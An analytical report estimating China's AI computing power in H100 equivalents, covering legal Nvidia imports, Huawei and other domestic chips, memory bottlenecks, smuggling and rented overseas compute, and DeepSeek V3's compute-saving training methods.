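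Nvidia's accounts raise some doubt about the 600,000 figure. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this total covers the whole Hopper family of chips, not only the H200. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan on the mainland a year earlier, or about $37,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, or the stock in Hong Kong may be smaller than the sources believe.

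If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than China's legal purchases of the previous six years combined. The American rules allowed much larger shipments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Beijing wants to rely less on American technology, and every H200 that a Chinese company buys is a sale that Huawei or a smaller rival might have made. Part of the 2026 shortage was Beijing's choice, so that year is hard to use as a test of the American controls. Chinese companies still clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October an H200 server on the mainland cost more than 6 million yuan, three times the price a year before.

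ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also rushed to buy much weaker chips, mainly to serve users. They ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that Nvidia can still export. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of such orders and that deliveries start in early 2027. A year earlier, major Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card.

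### What China's own chipmakers have produced

ChinaTalk counted the domestic chips in the same way.

| Maker or chip | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 201,798 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 498,971 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,030 |
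| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,560 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 0.19 | 36,729 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | | 904,388 |

Huawei accounts for 77 per cent of the total, and its 910C chip alone for 55 per cent. The 90 per cent range, 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, is wider than for foreign chips because the unit counts and ratings are both less certain.

The rating of the 910C matters most. Epoch AI says the chip has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format normally used for H100e, so it compares the two chips' speeds on 16-bit numbers instead. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the 910C does a little over three-quarters as many.

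The total depends on how the 910C is rated against an H100. If the chip were worth only 60 per cent of an H100, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured, the 650,000 chips would come to 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. Its rating would be lower still, at about 38 per cent, for a lab training in 8-bit floating point. An H100 runs 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit, but the 910C would have to do it at its 16-bit speed.

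| Rating of the 910C | 910C total (H100e) | All domestic chips | Domestic and legal foreign chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 per cent | 499,000 | 904,000 | 1,367,000 |
| 60 per cent | 390,000 | 795,000 | 1,258,000 |
| 38 per cent | 249,000 | 655,000 | 1,118,000 |

If a 910C is worth 60 per cent of an H100, the domestic total falls by 12 per cent and the combined total by 8 per cent. Even at 38 per cent, domestic chips provide more arithmetic capacity than all the foreign chips bought legally. That would change only if a 910C were worth less than a tenth of an H100.

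Peak arithmetic speed can also make a Chinese chip look worse than it is. By that measure, Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT counts as half an H100. DeepSeek's published results put it at 30 to 40 per cent of an Nvidia B200 in serving, according to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so a 950DT is worth about 0.75 to 1 H100 in serving. The difference probably comes from its memory, which is about as fast as an H100's.

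### Why Huawei can't simply make more

These chips are only partly domestic. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025 and would otherwise have produced far fewer chips.

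Once the foreign dies run out, Huawei will depend on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

SMIC could use more silicon to make up for this, but larger dies fail more often. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, and a single one can ruin a die, so the proportion of good dies drops exponentially as die area grows. In Epoch AI's example, a process that produces 70 per cent good dies at 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone chip, would produce 12 per cent at 800 square millimetres. The same formula gives about 18 per cent at 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two dies in a 910C, and 35 per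 cent at 400 square millimetres, the size of each of the two in an Ascend 950. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller for this reason.

Still, SMIC's output has grown. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck, because Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month and SMIC's advanced lines could make at least 45,000. Memory now limits production more than SMIC's capacity does.

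Epoch AI's estimate of the memory stockpile shows why. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight. Huawei built roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which needed 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million after allowing for the fifth of chips that fail in packaging. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI thinks memory smuggled in 2025 raised this to 430,000, and that Huawei will use up all the memory in 2026.

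| Huawei chip in 2026 | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips total about 880,000 H100e. The 910Cs account for about 340,000 of that, and the rest comes from the 950s, each equivalent to about half an H100. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, each equivalent to nearly four H100s on average, for a total of 23 million H100e. Huawei's output is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and under 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The chips with Chinese HBM account for about 120,000 H100e, or half of one per cent of Nvidia's output.

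The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, gets usable HBM3E, a recent generation, from only 20 to 30 per cent of its output, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix. It plans limited production by the end of the year. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8 to 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware also lists the 950PR as having HBM, while Epoch AI inferred slower memory from a purported photograph and the chip's low bandwidth. Huawei doesn't name its HBM supplier. If the 950PR does need real HBM, the estimate of 750,000 units looks doubtful too.

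Prices and waiting times also suggest that Chinese-made chips are in short supply. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,000), and Cambricon and smaller rivals also raised prices, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Some companies that ordered the 950DT in the autumn will wait until the second half of 2027. Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, according to Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), which cites a report that describes smugglers using decoy processors and routes through Hong Kong.

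Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease slowly as CXMT expands. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about one million H100e a year by 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

### Training on Ascend chips

A finished chip still needs software that turns a model's calculations into instructions for the hardware. Engineers at the leading labs have helped improve Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years by finding and reporting its faults. The equivalent for Chinese chips is buggy, unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

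Unreliable chips do more damage in training than in serving users. The chips in a training run wait for one another at every step, so one failure can stop them all. Engineers then restart from the last saved copy of the model and lose the work done since. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every four and a half hours. With chips that failed four times as often, it would stop about every hour. When a model is serving users, a chip failure interrupts only the answers being generated by the group of chips it belongs to.

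DeepSeek ran into these problems when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, Epoch AI reports. DeepSeek now runs a good deal of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend. According to TechNode (2026), it also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and currently has no plans to train on them.

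Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If true, this would show that Chinese chips can work together long enough to train a large model, but not that they do so efficiently, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much computing power the training used or wasted.

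Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs over a fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Huawei says it has installed more than 1,000 of the 910C systems. The equivalent built from 950DTs, which it intends mainly for training, was still in testing in late 2026, 聯合新聞網 reports. Chinese models released up to then can't have benefited from it.

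### A large share of a small market

Published claims put domestic chips at 40 to 90 per cent of the Chinese market, while Huawei's output is 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Most of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of sales in China and the second compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output. Huawei could supply nearly every AI chip sold in China and still make a small fraction of what Nvidia makes.

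The claims also differ because analysts count different things. Of the legal and domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count, domestic makers supplied 55 per cent by number and 66 per cent by H100 equivalents (H100e). Including smuggled chips lowers the H100e share to about 50 per cent, and also rating the 910C at 38 per cent of an H100 lowers it to 42 per cent.

Those figures cover everything bought since 2020, and sales in a single year can look very different. Huawei's 880,000 H100e for 2026 would be over 90 per cent of the market if the only other chips sold were the roughly 65,000 from Nvidia that $2.4 billion buys. Huang has said Nvidia's share of China's data-center market has fallen from near monopoly to effectively nothing. But if the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong counted as sold, Huawei's share would drop to about 60 per cent.

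Measuring by spending instead overstates how much computing power domestic chipmakers supply. A 950DT now costs nearly $40,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, which is rated to do almost seven times as much arithmetic.

Satellite images show the same shortage. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers from their cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available when they opened. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e, built from Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says that is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, more than all the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Ascend site in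 the same region as Horinger, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100e of 910Cs and a planned 388,000 by the autumn of 2027.

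## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

Legal purchases and domestic production account for about 1.4 million H100e. China's other two sources, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, leave far fewer records. Smugglers hide what they do. Renting abroad was legal until the rule of November 2026, but neither the cloud companies nor their Chinese customers publish how much they rent. These two sources probably supply about half of the computing power that Chinese companies can use, so any estimate of how short of chips they have been depends on quantities that nobody has counted.

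### From known cases to a total

Researchers can estimate how many chips are smuggled by counting those in known cases and estimating what share of the total they make up. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is four times the known number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses this method to estimate diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. The cases it lists from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations, total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

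Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI counts these servers as 141,000 H100e. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e because most of them seem to be Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300, the generation after the H100 and H200).

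Neither case is settled. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case believe that most of the servers went to China, but they give a value only for those that arrived in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. Megaspeed's missing chips could be somewhere other than China. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It also lowers all its estimates by about a fifth to account for false or exaggerated allegations.

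A smaller case shows why such discounts make sense. The founder of Hao Global, a Houston company, pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China. At $160 million, those chips would have cost about $90,000 each, more than twice the usual price, so most of the chips in the plea probably never arrived.

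The discounts matter less than the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled computing power that shows up in the known cases. A rough version of the model takes the midpoint of each range, so it counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest. That gives about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the discount of a fifth. Dividing this by the detection rate gives an estimate of all smuggled computing power.

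| Share of smuggling that investigators detect | Calculation | Smuggled H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 153,000 / 0.8 | 191,000 |
| 25 per cent | 153,000 / 0.25 | 612,000 |
| 10 per cent | 153,000 / 0.1 | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results. It gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly all of that spread.

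Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's median of 25 per cent draws on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch AI assumes a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The main text of its report gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. At 60 per cent, the rough calculation would give 255,000 H100e. The rate may also be low, because the Supermicro case, which makes up half of the known total, became public only after the scheme had run for many months. Another of the same size could still be undiscovered.

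### Counting the sellers in China

Selling smuggled chips is not illegal inside China, so reporters can find the sellers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

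For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle of those ranges is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 145,000. But a few very large sellers pull the average well above the middle. One of them, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in the months after the H20 licence requirement. If the number of chips per seller follows the same skewed curve that Epoch AI uses for the number of sellers, the average is about 2,700 chips and the total rises to about 250,000. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the big sellers, and counting small shops is a poor way to estimate their sales.

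This resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e over two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages it with the diversion estimate, which it weights more heavily, and gets 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

The combined range is probably too narrow, especially at the low end. It is narrower than either original range because errors in independent estimates partly cancel when averaged, but these two estimates are not fully independent. Both rely on press investigations, five of the cases appear in both, and the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in black-market sales in mid-2025 may include some of the same Supermicro servers. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, but under its own diversion estimate there is about a one in five chance that the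 total is lower.

### Other estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gave an earlier estimate of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, front companies posing as cloud providers buy in bulk and divert part of the order. CNAS also found 132 Chinese online listings for banned chips, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, and several brokers may have been advertising the same chips.

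ChinaTalk reused the 140,000 estimate for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. That simulation gave 312,000 H100e, for a two-year total of 452,000. Epoch AI converted all three estimates to the same units.

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100e | 90 per cent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
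| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well on the number of chips, but they share much of their reasoning. Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers in 2024 from CNAS, and ChinaTalk took its whole 2024 figure from CNAS. The estimates differ more on computing power because they rest on different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, each with at least 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. ChinaTalk counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100, although about a third of those in CNAS's model were older A100s.

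New evidence can also change these estimates substantially. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 H100e.

Two senior Biden administration officials gave a much lower figure of about 25,000 banned chips in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. If they were describing what the government knew when they left office in January 2025, their figure misses everything smuggled later that year. That would not explain the gap with a Chinese start-up founder's 2024 estimate, reported by CNAS, that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Official knowledge may lag behind the actual trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 56 banned chips bought by universities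 and research institutes over six months, plus 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. Those shipments come to about half of one per cent of the value in the Supermicro case.

Customs data provides a way to check for smuggling that doesn't depend on informants or prosecutors. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have much less to fear from Chinese customs. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips, though it may overlap with Megaspeed's missing chips, which were in Malaysia.

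The Malaysian gap could also have innocent explanations. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the last destination known when they leave. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who later resells it to China, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Mismatches between two countries' trade records are common. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes one in US trade with China that comes partly from underreported imports. The Malaysian gap is evidence that hundreds of thousands of H100e were smuggled, but it can't show whether the total was closer to 290,000 or 660,000.

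Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, assumed China would smuggle 276,000 chips in 2026, or 4 per cent of planned American output. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 690,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for the two previous years combined. Prosecutors have since broken up several large smuggling operations.

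A smuggled chip may also be less useful to a lab than its H100e rating suggests. Nvidia won't service clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Many buyers get chips in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, enough to serve users but far too few for a large training run.

### How much Chinese companies rent

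Renting avoided most of these problems, because the chips stayed in someone else's data center. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

Tencent's deal covers about 37,500 H100e, less than 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's median estimate of what Chinese companies rent. That estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned a range of sizes to each known cluster, of which the largest and least certain is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, using tender documents and press reports, and multiplied the sum by a factor for unreported rentals. That factor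 serves the same purpose as the detection rate in the smuggling model and has as little evidence behind it. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power goes to firms headquartered in China, and none would answer.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the lower bound on the computing power Chinese firms rent at about 670,000 H100e, the amount shown in press reports and company statements. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power leaves 16 million, subtracting the share that cloud companies set aside for American AI labs leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million available to rent.

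China would reach that upper bound only by renting every available chip in the world. King thinks the real figure is close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. But her lower bound leaves out any deal that reporters haven't found, so ChinaTalk's estimate of one million, about 50% higher, seems a reasonable middle estimate. Two million would be harder to believe, because the biggest deals involve new data centers and billions of dollars and are difficult to keep secret.

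### Training at a distance

ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips help much with training, arguing that latency, the delay while data travels, probably rules them out for large-scale runs.

However, the distance between a lab and its data center is not much of an obstacle. The chips in a training run must be close to one another, but the engineers can be anywhere. They send the code and data before the run and collect the finished model afterwards. Light in an optical fibre takes about 22 milliseconds to cover the 4,400 kilometres from Beijing to Johor. Even when the data center is serving users, the round trip adds only about as much time as an H100 needs to produce two words in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article made much the same objection and suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data are the bigger barrier.

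Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia by late 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Training abroad had increased steadily since Washington restricted the H20 that April. The companies can't take private data out of China, so they have to train models customized on a Chinese client's records at home. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to bring the resulting models home. The difficulty of moving the data did not stop them. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, which suggests that Tencent had been able to train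 on rented chips.

The evidence about Moonshot is weaker. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* reports that a person familiar with Moonshot's purchasing told Bloomberg the company gets Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but left open whether it rents or buys them. According to the same account, Moonshot leases about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, which denies only that they are H200s. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot pieced together capacity from several cloud providers while developing Kimi K3. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) includes the accusation that Moonshot trained partly in Thailand and the Chinese embassy's reply that the accusations against the company were unfounded. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot was looking for clusters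 of at least 8,000 chips in Europe, mainly to serve users but also for training. This evidence makes training abroad likely but doesn't show where Kimi K3's main run took place.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have got those chips by renting or smuggling them. DeepSeek, which had an early stock of Nvidia chips, was still training in China in late 2025.

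Latency makes it hard for a lab to combine rented clusters in Malaysia, Japan and Europe into one training run, because the chips would have to wait for data to cross oceans. The largest run a Chinese lab can do abroad therefore depends on the biggest single site it can rent, not on the full million rented H100e.

Renting has also been expensive for the smaller labs. In August 2026 Moonshot signed contracts for 32 servers with B300 chips, valued at 13.5 million yuan each, roughly 350 per cent above the going American rate, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot also agreed to pay about half of a $150 million Indonesian rental in advance, compared with the usual 15 per cent or so. Moonshot dropped that deal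 after the November rule.

### The national total

ChinaTalk's estimates for four sources of computing power add up to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. They are 463,000 H100e of legal foreign chips, 904,000 of domestic chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 1,026,000 of rented computing power. The table shows how the shares change if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate replaces ChinaTalk's, and how they differ in the Institute for Progress's count from autumn 2026. The institute's total comes from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* and its shares from Hindustan Times.

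| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | ChinaTalk with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | Institute for Progress, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign and domestic chips | 1.37 million (48%) | 1.37 million (45%) | about 2.7 million (58%) |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million (16%) | 0.66 million (22%) | about 0.9 million (20%) |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (36%) | 1.03 million (34%) | about 1 million (22%) |
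| Total | 2.8 million | 3.1 million | 4.6 million |

The institute's total is higher mostly because it is for a later date. ChinaTalk's legal and domestic chips plus the 880,000 H100e that Huawei was expected to make in 2026 come to about 2.2 million. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and the few H200s that Beijing let in could supply most of the rest. Rented computing power is about the same in both counts, so its share fell because everything else grew.

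ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips' share of China's computing power also fell, from over a third in April to about a fifth in November, when it used a new model for its estimate. It estimates that rented chips still make up a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. A lab that wants to train a leading model depends more on the supply of powerful chips in large clusters than on the national total, so rented chips are more useful to it than their share of that total suggests.

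The smuggled share also depends on whether the total includes rented chips. Epoch AI leaves them out and describes its estimated 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's computing power, while the table includes them and gives 22 per cent.

Whether to count chips rented abroad also explains most of the difference between two estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, and 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure for China is 2.8 million H100e, or 14 per cent of the 20 million that it counts the leading chip designers as having sold. That figure includes chips rented abroad, such as B200s in Johor, which a customs count would assign to Malaysia. Without the rented chips, it falls to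 1.8 million, or 9 per cent. The two counts cover slightly different periods, so the match is loose, but it suggests that ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China is about right.

A Chinese government figure suggests a similar total. A reader of ChinaTalk's count cited an official speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted operations on 16-bit numbers, of which an H100 does 0.99 petaflops, or half that if they counted 8-bit operations.

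### Estimating the total from demand

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino based on how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need, rather than on a count of chips. He too arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk presents the match as a sign that both estimates may be right.

Corvino estimated that serving users, running recommendation systems, conducting surveillance and doing other everyday work would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumed that chips in service work 55 per cent of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. For training, he took DeepSeek's published figure for V3, raised it by half in case the company had understated it, and scaled it up to all the Chinese labs. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilization, each H100e provides 2,336 hours,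 so China needs 128,000 for training. Together, everyday work and training need about 558,000 H100e. He estimated that 20 per cent of the national stock is in use at any given moment, so he divided by that share and got a required stock of 2.8 million H100e.

The last step is doubtful. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because he had divided by 55 per cent and allowed for training clusters that stand unused most of the year. Dividing again by 20 per cent counts the same idle time twice. His estimate has 237,000 H100e running for everyday work and an average of about 34,000 for training, or 271,000 in total. If that is 20 per cent of the stock, the stock is about 1.4 million H100e. His full range of 10 to 30 per cent gives a stock of between 0.9 million and 2.7 million, so even the lowest rate does not produce 2.8 million.

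The two estimates are independent in the sense that the authors, though colleagues, worked separately, used largely different data, and compared totals only at the end. But the demand estimate is too imprecise to confirm the other one. Even with his original method, Corvino's total ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million H100e depending on the utilization rate, which he took from conversations and other people's guesses. With so much uncertainty, the two estimates could easily agree by chance. Corrected for the double counting, his method suggests a stock nearer to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk places inside China than to its 2.8 million total, though the range is too wide to rule out either.

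## How DeepSeek and others train with fewer chips

DeepSeek trained V3, China's most famous model, on 2,048 H800s, or about one chip for every 1,400 H100e in ChinaTalk's total for the country. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 2,048 weakened chips are enough for that, a shortage may slow Chinese labs much less than Washington hoped. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the training methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can work out roughly what each one saves and whether a lab with plenty of chips would have wanted it too.

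### Using part of the model at a time

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in small networks called experts, 256 to a layer. A component called the router scores these experts for each token and picks the top eight. One additional expert processes every token. In total, V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token.

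Training compute depends on the active parameters. To guess the next token, a model does a multiplication and an addition for each of them. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier, is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times as much.

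DeepSeek's V3 was trained with 42 per cent of the compute used for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters. Qwen trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests, including MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, on which V3 scored 64 per cent and Qwen 58. A dense model with V3's 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times V3's compute to train on the same text, but that comparison exaggerates the saving, because a much smaller dense model can be just as good.

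The design works well only if the experts get similar amounts of work. Otherwise some chips sit idle while others have a backlog. Earlier labs added a penalty for imbalance during training, which makes the model slightly worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead lowers an expert's score slightly when it has too much work and raises it when it has too little. On a test model with 229 billion parameters, the change raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 70.7 to 74.5 per cent and left general knowledge about the same.

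### Less memory, shorter numbers and two tokens at once

When a model generates text, it uses a step called attention to look back at the earlier tokens of the conversation. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. This working data is called the key-value cache, and the chip has to read it separately for each conversation.

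In a standard design of V3's size, each layer would store 32,768 numbers per token. V3 stores a compressed version of 512 numbers, plus 64 that help keep track of the token's position. DeepSeek calls this method multi-head latent attention and had already used it in V2 in May 2024. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 400. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

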